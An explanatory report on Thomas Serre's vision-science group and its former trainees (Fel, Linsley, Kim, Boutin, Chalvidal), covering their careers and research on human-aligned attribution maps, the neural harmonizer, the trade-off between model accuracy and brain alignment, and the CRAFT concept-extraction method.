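# Thomas Serre's students and their influence on explainability and NeuroAI research

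## Who trained with Thomas Serre, and where they work now

Thomas Serre is a vision scientist and professor of psychology and computer science at Brown University. His research group studies how the brain recognises what we see, and compares human vision with that of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several people who trained there went on to work on explainability, the attempt to find out why an AI model gives the answers it does. Others build models inspired by the wiring of the brain's visual system. The trainees mentioned most often are Thomas Fel, Junkyung Kim and Mathieu Chalvidal, who were doctoral students, and Drew Linsley and Victor Boutin, who were postdoctoral researchers.

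Serre came to neuroscience from engineering. He received a master's degree from Télécom Bretagne in France in 2000 and a doctorate in neuroscience from MIT in 2006, according to *Thomas Serre*, a biography from ELLIS Alicante, a research institute where he is an associate scientist. Neurotree's *Thomas Serre, PhD*, part of an academic family tree that its users edit, lists his doctoral supervisor as Tomaso Poggio, who builds computational models of vision and learning. Serre also holds an international chair at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, and three of the five trainees worked with him through Toulouse.

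The group studies whether machines see as people do. A person and a model can both label a photograph "rabbit" while relying on different parts of it. The person might use the face, for example, and the model the grass. Their scores on a recognition test would not reveal the difference. To find it, researchers need to record which parts of an image people use and get the same information from the model.

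### Neural networks, attribution maps and NeuroAI

A deep neural network for vision takes in an image as a grid of numbers that give the strength of each colour at each point. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each containing many simple units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the results and outputs a single number, called its activation. The last layer produces a score for every category the network can name, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

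Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. They start out random, and a training procedure runs the network on labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 categories. After each small batch, the procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can see everything inside it, including every weight, but researchers do not yet know what it means, so Fel prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" in an interview with Lang (2026), *A Beautiful Puzzle*.

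An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is one attempt to get at the meaning. It is a heatmap laid over the image that shows how much each part affected the model's decision. One way to make such a map is to cover a small patch of the photograph, run the network again and measure how far the score for "rabbit" drops. Repeating this across the whole picture gives a number for every patch, and the patches with the largest drops get the hottest colour. Other methods leave the picture unchanged and calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed a little. Both kinds of map show where the evidence was in the image, but not what the network detected there. A hot spot on a rabbit's ear could come from a network that detects ears or from one that detects fur.

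NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to build or judge AI models, and AI models to study the brain. Linsley works in both directions. On his Brown University page, he asks whether biological vision can inspire better AI and whether AI can help people understand the brain. For the first question, he builds recurrent networks, whose units update one another over several steps instead of in a single pass, because the visual cortex has many feedback connections. For the second, he uses deep networks to reconstruct neural circuits from electron microscope images. Researchers judge a network by treating it as a hypothesis about the visual system and checking it against brain recordings or human behaviour, a check that a network can fail even if it is excellent at naming objects.

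### Thomas Fel

Fel is the trainee most closely tied to explainability. He took an engineering degree in Toulouse and then became a doctoral student at ANITI under Serre. His old profile on the Serre Lab website, *Thomas Fel*, lists the French national railway company, SNCF, as the sponsor of his thesis. Railways run many critical systems, and Fel argues in the thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that the opacity of neural networks is a major obstacle to using them in such systems.

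Fel defended his thesis on 25 July 2024 at the Toulouse doctoral school for mathematics and computer science, with Serre as thesis director. Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist at the Toulouse brain research centre CerCo who has published with Serre's group, was an examiner on the committee, not a supervisor. In his acknowledgements, Fel thanks the AI team at SNCF and the team of DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable and explainable AI for safety-critical uses. He also thanks Linsley, whom he met at Brown and describes as another exceptional mentor. Linsley was a postdoc in Providence, while Fel's degree, his sponsor and his director's academic chair were all French. The methods in the thesis include CRAFT, which is designed to find both the visual patterns a model relies on and their location.

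Fel went from Toulouse to Harvard University's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, and spent almost two years there as a research fellow. He told Lang that he arrived with plenty of methods for analyzing vision models but no good account of why they worked. The methods turned out to share an old technique from signal processing called dictionary learning, which finds a small set of recurring patterns in a large set of observations and describes each observation as a combination of a few of them. When the technique is applied to a neural network, the observations are lists of activations and the patterns are candidates for what the network has learned to detect. Fel and his Harvard advisers, Talia Konkle, Demba Ba and Martin Wattenberg, then asked what the successful versions of the technique assume about a network's internal geometry. They concluded that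 these versions assume a model encodes far more features than it has units by keeping the features' directions nearly at right angles to one another.

In February 2026, when the interview appeared, Fel was about to leave for Goodfire, a company that does research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). He said he chose it because he could continue his own research there for at least three years and because it was small enough for one researcher to make a difference. He also prefers to follow "people rather than companies", and his frequent collaborator Ekdeep Singh Lubana was already there. He said he had spent two years describing the geometry of vision models and now hoped to find the algorithm they run, in a form compact enough for a person to read and criticise.

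Fel did move to Goodfire. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper published in June, has Fel as first author and Serre as a co-author, so the two were still collaborating two years after Fel's doctorate. Fel, Kowal and Byun explained the work on the company's website in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. These publications are the latest firm evidence of where Fel works.

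The paper continues the Harvard research but changes one of its basic assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, the most popular tool for dictionary learning on neural networks, rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, and researchers read each direction as one concept. A single direction is a poor fit for a concept that varies, such as an arch, which has a foot and a crown, or a curve, which can point any way. The new method groups directions into blocks, keeps only the few blocks that respond most strongly to an input, and lets everything inside those blocks vary freely. The active block identifies the concept, and the position within the block identifies its version.

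Fel and colleagues first tried this on artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their three variants recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. This test favours the new method because the data follow the structure it assumes, which Fel and colleagues call a hypothesis about real networks. The result on DINOv3, a widely used vision model, is more informative. Although each block had room for 16 dimensions, the method rarely used more than about four. Most concepts came out as two- to four-dimensional, whereas one would expect a number close to one if concepts were single directions.

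Goodfire's future is less settled than it was when Fel joined. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership. The report links Altman's interest to the work of Nick Cammarata, one of Fel's co-authors on the June paper. A sale could well remove Fel's third reason for joining, and perhaps the first.

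### Drew Linsley and Junkyung Kim

Linsley took his doctorate at Boston College, came to Brown as Serre's postdoc and stayed. His Brown page, which lists papers up to 2025, gives his title as Assistant Professor (Research), a research-faculty post. He has funding from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. He has his own research programme but remains closely tied to Serre, who co-authored 20 of the 21 publications Linsley selected for the page.

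He collected ClickMe, a dataset of half a million maps of what people attend to when they recognise objects, and has also worked on recurrent networks, object tracking, prostate cancer slides and the detection of dying cells. He also connects the other trainees. He and Kim wrote papers on recurrent vision from 2018 onwards, and he and Fel wrote papers in 2022 and 2023 comparing models with people and with monkey brains. He is probably the person to start with when tracing how ideas moved between the Providence and Toulouse halves of the group.

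Kim was at Brown before either of them. He earned his first degree there, in intelligent systems, in 2014 and went on to a doctorate in Serre's department. The Serre Lab page *Junkyung Kim* lists his subject as "visual routines", the step-by-step operations that seeing sometimes requires. For example, to follow one line through a tangle, a person has to move their attention along it. Kim was interested in how people learn to direct attention and working memory through such steps.

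Kim very likely works at Google DeepMind, though the evidence is indirect. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers of his from 2022, one on explainability, with Nicholas Roy and Neil Rabinowitz, and one on how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) generalise. Serre is not a co-author of either. A second, automated bibliography, *Junkyung Kim*, adds papers from two Google DeepMind projects, a 2024 paper on agents that follow instructions in simulated worlds and the October 2025 paper on Gemini Robotics 1.5. However, neither bibliography lists an employer, and the automated one seems to include a namesake's work, because it also lists two 2019 papers from a consumer electronics conference, on a chip design and on detecting epileptic seizures. The papers make a DeepMind post probable up to October 2025, but they don't establish his job title or whether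 he is still there.

He still did some neuroscience. In 2023, he and Matthew Ricci published a model of how a cell in the cerebellum keeps time. They had earlier written about neural networks' difficulty in judging whether two shapes are the same.

### Victor Boutin and Mathieu Chalvidal

Boutin joined Serre after finishing a doctorate at Aix-Marseille University in 2020 under the neuroscientist Laurent Perrinet. The original project was a drone that a rescuer could steer with arm signals, using a vision system modelled on the brain. Much of his published work from that period concerns the early visual cortex, particularly how feedback between layers of neurons helps join up contours and clean up noisy images. By the end of 2020 he was writing papers with Serre.

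Victor Boutin of the Serre Lab was a postdoc first at ANITI and then at Brown. He says he aims to understand how the visual cortex can generalise a concept from a small amount of labelled data. People can usually draw a passable new version of an unfamiliar written character after seeing one example, and Boutin compared them with image-generating models on that kind of task.

Two accounts of Boutin's present job conflict. On his personal page, *Victor Boutin*, he calls himself a consultant who develops generative models that behave more like people. His former supervisor, Perrinet, describes him on a page also titled *Victor Boutin* as a permanent researcher of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at CerCo in Toulouse. Perrinet's account is almost certainly the current one, because it follows Boutin through a further postdoc at CerCo in 2023 and then into the permanent post,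 while the newest papers on Boutin's own page date from 2022. He therefore works in the same city as Serre's French chair, and at the same centre as VanRullen.

Much less information is available about Chalvidal. Serre Lab's *Mathieu Chalvidal* lists him as a first-year doctoral student at ANITI, and a label beside his name indicates that he later completed the doctorate. He researched networks that modify themselves as they run. The profile does not mention a second supervisor, though VanRullen would have been a natural choice because he is based in Toulouse and has written papers with Serre's group. Chalvidal's current workplace is unknown.

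## Comparing models with people: ClickMe and the neural harmonizer

Attribution maps provide the model data for a comparison with people, but the human data is harder to collect. Eye tracking is slow and expensive, and in most eye-tracking studies people look at pictures without a task, so their gaze may have little to do with recognising an object. Serre's group collected the human data through a game instead.

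### Two games for collecting human maps

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game for two players. The teacher sees a photograph, while the student starts with a blank square. As the teacher drags a mouse over the most useful parts of the photograph, small patches of it appear on the student's screen until the student types the right name. Pairs score better if they need fewer patches, so teachers have a reason to start with the most informative part. Once the teacher begins, patches appear continuously and each must fall close to the last, which stops teachers from scattering them across the image.

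Averaging the patches over many pairs gives a human importance map, a heatmap of the parts people chose as useful for recognising the object. Sixty players produced maps for 200 ImageNet photographs in two experiments. To measure agreement, the researchers split the players into random halves and compared the halves' maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels' importance identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in the other.

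The agreement with a network was much weaker, and it depended on how the researchers drew the network's map. For VGG16, a standard image network of the time, the correlation with the human maps was 0.33 using a method that traces responsibility for a decision back through the layers, but 0.03 using one that measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. A low score can therefore reflect the attribution method as well as the model.

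Pairing players who were online at the same time was impractical for more than a few hundred images. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced one of the two players, the student, with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the important parts, while the network classifies the object from those parts alone. A round lasts at most seven seconds, and the player earns more points the sooner the correct category is among the network's top five predictions. Between February and September 2017, 1,235 people made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. In images of animals, including snakes, they nearly always painted the face.

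Players don't seem to have learned to paint what helped the network answer correctly instead of what they found useful themselves. The 200 most frequent players got the network to answer correctly in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of their games. On ten images that appeared in both ClickMe and Clicktionary, the maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59. Single ClickMe maps are fairly noisy, however. Two people's maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58, and even maps of two different images reached 0.18, which suggests that players have some painting habits that don't depend on the picture.

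The researchers also tested whether the painted parts are enough for recognition. They flashed partly hidden photographs at 120 people, who had to decide very quickly whether each one showed an animal. People who saw the parts that ClickMe players chose reached their best performance with only 6% of the pixels visible. A second group, who saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture freely, needed the whole image to reach theirs.

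Linsley and colleagues then used the maps to train a version of ResNet-50, another standard network, with added attention modules. An attention module multiplies the network's activity at each place in the image by a learned number, which strengthens the activity in some places and weakens it in others. Training penalized the network whenever its pattern of attention differed from the human map.

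Guidance from the human maps cut the share of wrong first answers from 53.9% to 49.3% when the network was trained on the ClickMe images alone. The match between the network's attention and the human maps rose from 64% to 89% of the agreement between people. On all of ImageNet, where only about 16% of the images had maps, the error fell by much less, from 27.3% to 26.2%. The fine detail of the maps mattered. When the researchers instead used plain rectangles around the painted areas, the error on the smaller set was 58.1%, worse than with no human guidance.

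### The trade-off between accuracy and alignment

By 2022, image networks were far more accurate than those of 2017, and the group could ask whether they had also become more like people. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 models with the ClickMe maps. They used the gradient, one of the oldest attribution methods, because it would work on every model without special settings. It measures the effect of a small change to each pixel.

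The human alignment score was the average rank correlation between a model's maps and the human maps, divided by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a model's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match one another.

No model came close. The best was DenseNet121 at 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment went down as accuracy went up. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, classifying 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but its alignment was only 22%. BagNet33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off.

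Two observers can pick out the same parts of an image and still use them differently, so Fel and colleagues added a timed test. They recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs with 1% to 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had ranked as important visible. Participants had 550 milliseconds to say whether there was an animal. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of pixels visible, did the same for the models and compared the curves. Here too, the more accurate models tended to be less like people, and BagNet33 matched people most closely.

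### How the neural harmonizer works

The neural harmonizer is the group's remedy. It is a training procedure that rewards a network for correct answers and for having an attribution map like the human one. Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, and the harmonizer's loss for one photograph is:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + C + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The terms are as follows:

- **g and φ** are the two maps. The model's map, g, is its gradient, and φ is the human importance map.
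- **Pᵢ** is level i of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies of a map in which each copy is blurrier and smaller than the one before. The loss compares the maps at every level, so a network can get credit for the right general area even if the details are wrong.
- **z** standardises a map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gradients and click counts have different units, and without this step the comparison would be meaningless.
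- **The plus sign** turns every negative value into zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.
- **The double bars** stand for the distance between the two results: square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
- **C** is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the right category a low probability.
- **The last term** discourages large weights, written θ. The two λs set how much the map penalty and the weight penalty count.

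For example, if an image has four pixels and the pyramid has a single level, the human map might be (4, 2, 1, 1). Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.22, so standardising gives (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82), and removing the negative values leaves (1.63, 0, 0, 0). If the model's map is (1, 1, 2, 4), the same steps give (0, 0, 0, 1.63). The model puts all its above-average importance on the wrong pixel, and the distance between the two results is 2.31. A model map of (40, 20, 10, 10) would incur no penalty, because after standardising it is identical to the human map. A network therefore has to change which pixels matter most to reduce the penalty, and can't do so by making its whole gradient larger or smaller.

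Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way, using the map penalty only on images that had ClickMe maps and the other terms alone on the rest. A vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, gained the most. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by about 4%. EfficientNetB0 had the smallest gain in accuracy, with almost no improvement, but its alignment also rose a lot.

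The loss trains the network to score well on ClickMe, so a better score is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the test images are new. The timed test is stronger evidence because the loss does not address how quickly accuracy should rise as more of an animal becomes visible. The harmonized ViT was still much closer to the human curve than the ordinary ViT.

### From behaviour to the brain

If the most accurate models have stopped resembling people, they may also have stopped resembling the brain. In the early 2010s, researchers found that networks trained to name objects could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. More accurate networks made better predictions, so neuroscientists could reasonably hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by making networks more accurate.

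In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that this relationship had reversed. They first looked at published scores for 104 models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that tests models against neural recordings. In all three sets of inferotemporal recordings, the newer and more accurate models made worse predictions of neural responses.

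The researchers then used neural recordings from two monkeys, each of which had seen its own set of 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared many times in different positions, so that the neurons responded to one part of it after another. This produced a map of which parts of the photograph drove the neurons. For each of 135 models, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the activity of the model's units, then tested it on a photograph left out of the fitting.

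The same trade-off appeared when models were used to predict neurons' responses. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted them as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. Neither learning without labels nor training on images designed to fool the network helped, although other researchers had proposed both as ways to make models more like biological vision. The best units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, objects and things that tend to appear near faces.

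Six harmonized networks predicted the neurons' activity better than any of the 135, in both monkeys. This is striking because they had learned from people's mouse movements and their training included no brain data. They still explained only 50–60% of the variance in that activity.

The recordings are also narrow, covering 28 photographs and 95 neurons from areas that respond strongly to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the trade-off also appears in the Brain-Score data, which come from neurons that respond to objects. This answers the concern about the trade-off, but it answers the concern about the harmonizer less fully, because the harmonizer's reported gains come from the face areas.

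Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) turned these results into a general argument in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They tested hundreds of models from a public library on a corrected version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one image. Of these, 111 were as accurate as five people who had classified most of the same images, and four were more accurate.

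On each of three benchmarks, models became more like primates up to a certain accuracy and then less so:

| Benchmark | Where the trend turned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score recordings | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet | The best models explained about half of the neural variance, and later ones explained less |
| Recordings mapped across the image | TResNet, a faster version of ResNet | EVA-02, a 2023 model more accurate than people, did no better than a small network from 2019 |
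| ClickMe maps | A ResNet trained on images designed to fool it | The best model captured about half of the variance in the human maps |

The researchers also asked which features of a model went with better predictions of neurons' responses. Among the less accurate models, higher accuracy and more training data were each associated with better predictions. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they examined, including size, type of architecture and variety of training data, explained why some models predicted neurons better than others.

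From this, they argue that vision scientists should build their own models instead of waiting for AI companies to produce better ones. They suggest training networks on something closer to an animal's experience, such as moving scenes in a simulated world, and regard the harmonizer as proof that deep networks can still model biological vision. The suggestion is plausible but untested at the scale they have in mind, and they admit that smaller attempts gave mixed results. The three benchmarks are also not fully independent of the group's earlier work, which used the same human maps and neural recordings in 2022 and 2023. No reply to the paper appears to have been published.

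### How well the argument holds up

People tend to paint near the middle of a photograph, where the object usually is. To test how much this matters, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and used it as a guess for every image. Only 42 of the 84 models did better than this guess. No ordinary model scored above 38%, so the averaged map must have scored below that, and a bias towards the centre can't explain the harmonized ViT's 72.6%. But because half of the ordinary models did not beat the averaged map, their ranking looks shaky, and a gap of a few points between two of them probably means little.

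The gradient itself is a second problem. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel, Boutin, Serre and colleagues (2023) showed that gradient maps contain a lot of fine-grained noise. They traced much of it to max-pooling, a step in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. When the gradient passes back through that step, it reaches only the position of the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

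Filtering out the fine detail made the maps more faithful to the model. Their measure of faithfulness compares the model's confidence when the highest-ranked pixels are added first with its confidence when they are removed first. For plain gradients on a ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.28. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail, which is a reason to expect such noise, and that averaging over altered copies of the image reduces it.

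Human maps are smooth, so a noisy gradient will match them poorly even if the model relies on the right parts of the image. This noise could have lowered the scores in the 2022 study, by different amounts for different models. It could also make the harmonizer seem more effective than it is, because the harmonizer may raise alignment partly by reducing noise in the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues did not compare their filtered maps with human ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also found that filtering made less difference for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet.

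Two findings suggest that noise in the attribution maps does not fully explain the drop in alignment. The 2025 paper used smoothed gradients and still found that alignment fell among the most accurate models, although the top score was higher, at about half the variance in the human maps, and came from a different model. The monkey studies are stronger evidence because they compare a model's activity with that of neurons, without using attribution maps. I expect better maps to change individual scores considerably, but the overall trend much less.

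A third difficulty is that some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Fel and colleagues point out that a model that scores above 85% may have picked up quirks of the dataset that no person would use. The trade-off would then reflect ImageNet as well as accuracy in general. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by using corrected labels, and the reversal still appeared. But the models had learned from ImageNet's original images and labels, so the corrected test can't rule out that they learned shortcuts from them.

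The most interesting challenge comes from outside the group. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that blurring the test images makes models behave more like people, without retraining. The main measure was error consistency, the extent to which a model and a person get the same images wrong, beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The images were distorted in various ways, and people had seen each for only 200 milliseconds.

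Slightly blurring images raised error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 for a large OpenCLIP model, a type that learns from images and their captions. The average between two people is 0.43. Blurring also made the model rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. The researchers think blurring has these effects because the eye and early visual system also blur images, especially ones that appear only briefly. The best amount of blur for the model was close to the amount predicted from measurements of human vision.

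This suggests that some of the gap between models and people comes from the sharpness of what they see, and that a model may be able to close it without human maps. It also complicates the idea of a trade-off. The blur reduced the model's accuracy on the distorted images from 78% to the human level of 72%, which helps on this measure because a model that makes almost no mistakes can't share many with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the maximum possible error consistency peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

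Correlations with ClickMe maps and neural recordings have no such built-in limit, so the arithmetic can't explain the group's results. Wolff and colleagues partly agree with the group, since they expect any machine with superhuman accuracy to use features that people don't. They cite the ClickMe paper as one approach to alignment but do not test their models on its maps. It is still unknown whether a little blur would also bring a model's attribution maps closer to the human ones, but this would be fairly easy to test.

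## From heatmaps to concepts: user tests, CRAFT and Xplique

The neural harmonizer uses attribution maps to compare models with people. Most researchers use these maps to help someone understand a model, and Serre's group had already tested how well the maps do that. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues held that people understand a model if they can predict its answers to new images, right or wrong.

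### Testing heatmaps on people

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening out uncooperative participants, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most also saw attribution maps made by one of six methods while studying. Nobody saw a map during the test, because it might have given away the answer.

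A baseline group saw no maps. Because any heatmap might make people pay closer attention, a control group saw maps unrelated to the model, which showed what tends to catch the eye in a picture. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the baseline group's accuracy, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half the images, so knowing about dogs did little to help people predict its answers. Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to mark broad regions, produced the best maps, with a score of 1.34. By the last round, people who had studied these maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for the baseline group.

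The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The best methods scored 1.13, a smaller but still significant gain. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet model often confuses. No method beat the baseline, and scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

Fel concludes in his thesis that the maps are good enough to expose biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. The leaf task doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because it was hard for non-experts and the maps still helped.

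Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed on the foxes. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes doesn't show how the model tells them apart. The correlation was strong, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. Neither the maps' faithfulness to the model nor their visual complexity explained the failure, and if anything the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

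Fel drew two hypotheses from this and organised the rest of his thesis around them. The first is that the problem lies in the models, which reason too differently from people. The neural harmonizer was meant to correct this. The second is that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a model's output but not what the model detects there, a limitation he addresses with CRAFT.

### How CRAFT works

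Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe a method that finds the concepts a trained network uses for a class, without anyone having to name them in advance. Each concept is again a direction in the network's activations, and the method has six steps:

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to one class, such as "chain saw". Images it got wrong stay in, because the aim is to explain the model's decisions, not the correct labels.
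2. Cut random crops from these images, resize them and record the network's activations at a late layer. Averaging over positions gives one list of numbers per crop, so that grass at the top of a picture counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom.
3. Stack the lists into a table, A, and look for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product UWᵀ is as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can add up but never cancel out. This favours recognisable parts, such as an engine or a saw blade.
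4. If a concept makes no sense to people, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factoring at an earlier layer. Late layers tend to merge different things that belong to the same class, while earlier layers still keep them apart.
5. Rank the concepts by their total Sobol index, which measures how much each one affects the class score.
6. For a new image, find the amounts of the known concepts that best rebuild its activations. Then make an ordinary attribution map for one of those amounts instead of for the class score, which shows where in the image the concept is.

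The last step is difficult because most attribution methods need a gradient, but the amounts come from a search. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which obtains the gradient from the mathematical conditions that the best solution has to satisfy.

The Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that traces variation in a model's output to its inputs. Fel, Chalvidal, Serre and others had already used it in 2021 to make attribution maps. They hid many combinations of image regions and calculated how much of the variation in the model's score came from each region. According to Fel, the method took half the computing time of the best earlier one, because its combinations are spread more evenly than random ones.

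CRAFT does the same with concepts. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get a class score, Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here M₋ᵢ is the random numbers for all the concepts except i. The numerator is the variance of the score when those numbers are fixed and only the number for concept i changes, averaged over many settings of those fixed numbers. The denominator is the total variance of the score.

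Suppose three crops have the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). These can all be built from two concepts: (1, 0, 1), which might represent a saw blade, and (0, 1, 0), which might represent a tree trunk. The first crop's activations are 2 times the blade concept, the second's are 3 times the trunk concept, and the third's are the sum of the first two.

If the class score is the sum of the third crop's two amounts, then Y = 2M₁ + 3M₂. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. The blade therefore contributes 4/12 to the variance of Y and the trunk 9/12, so their shares are 4/13 (31%) and 9/13 (69%).

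These shares add up to 1 because the concepts affect the score independently. If the score were instead the product M₁M₂, each concept would have a total index of 4/7. The two indices would add up to more than 1 because each includes the full effect of the concepts' interaction.

The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a man on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a "shovel". CRAFT found two main concepts behind the mistake, dirt and ski trousers. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski trousers when they shovel snow. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

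This account is plausible, but people gave the name "ski trousers" to a group of crops, and the network may have responded to something narrower, such as thick folds of pale cloth. Changing the trousers in the picture and running the network again would be a good test.

### How well CRAFT performed

Fel and colleagues evaluated CRAFT with the same user test as the heatmaps. They also tested ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images, and a version of CRAFT without the maps that locate each concept.

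| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Fel and colleagues report a significant improvement in two of the three tasks. In the last round of the husky and wolf task, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted an impressive 95.5% of the model's answers. CRAFT's lead over heatmaps on the leaf task is tiny, and only 32 people were in the CRAFT group. The heatmap and baseline scores come from the earlier study, so those groups and the CRAFT group took the test at different times.

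The fox task is a bigger problem for the second hypothesis. It was the reason for thinking that people need to know what a model sees, but CRAFT's explanations, which are supposed to tell them, did not help. In the last round, people who had studied these explanations were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 59% for the baseline group. Either people's main difficulty was something else, or CRAFT's concepts were too coarse to distinguish two similar kinds of fox.

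Another experiment tested whether splitting concepts makes them clearer. The researchers showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people sets of five crops and asked them to find the one from a different concept. With the split concepts, the non-experts' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. The experts' rose from 70% to 75%, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one, both groups chose the narrower one about three-quarters of the time.

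The Sobol ranking also did better than TCAV, an older measure based on gradients. Across more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the Sobol order lowered the class score faster than removing them in the TCAV order. As a further check, the researchers ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, and the concepts it found were mostly colours.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge several limits of CRAFT. Some concepts are hard to name, so people may see what they expect in them, and no formula measures how understandable a concept is. The factorization may have more than one solution, although results varied little between runs. CRAFT also needs many images of a class, so it is less suitable where data is scarce.

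### Xplique and MACO

Fel also helped make these methods easier for others to use. He built Xplique, a free software toolbox, with Lucas Hervier, Antonin Poché and others, and its code is on the DEEL project's GitHub account. It includes attribution methods, concept methods, feature visualisation and measures for checking explanations. According to Fel, it covered more than 50 research papers and had over 500 GitHub stars by 2024.

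The group used Xplique in its own research, including for CRAFT and MACO. Fel listed himself as a maintainer in 2024, but it is unclear who maintains it now that he has moved to Goodfire. It is also unclear how many people outside the group use the toolbox, since GitHub stars show interest but not necessarily use.

MACO is a feature visualisation method, meaning it generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or concept. It keeps the image looking natural by fixing the strength of its coarse and fine detail. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images were more helpful than those from an established method for predicting what would activate a unit.

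Fel combined CRAFT and MACO in Lens, a website that shows a ResNet-50's ten most important concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

CRAFT was one of several methods for finding concepts, and researchers had little basis for choosing between them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they are all forms of dictionary learning and differ only in the rules they impose:

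| Technique | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, used by ACE | Each crop gets exactly one concept | Can't describe a crop that contains both a blade and a trunk |
| Principal component analysis | Concepts are at right angles to one another | Rebuilds activations well, but can miss something that every image in the class shares |
| Non-negative factorisation, used by CRAFT | No negative numbers | Concepts combine as parts |
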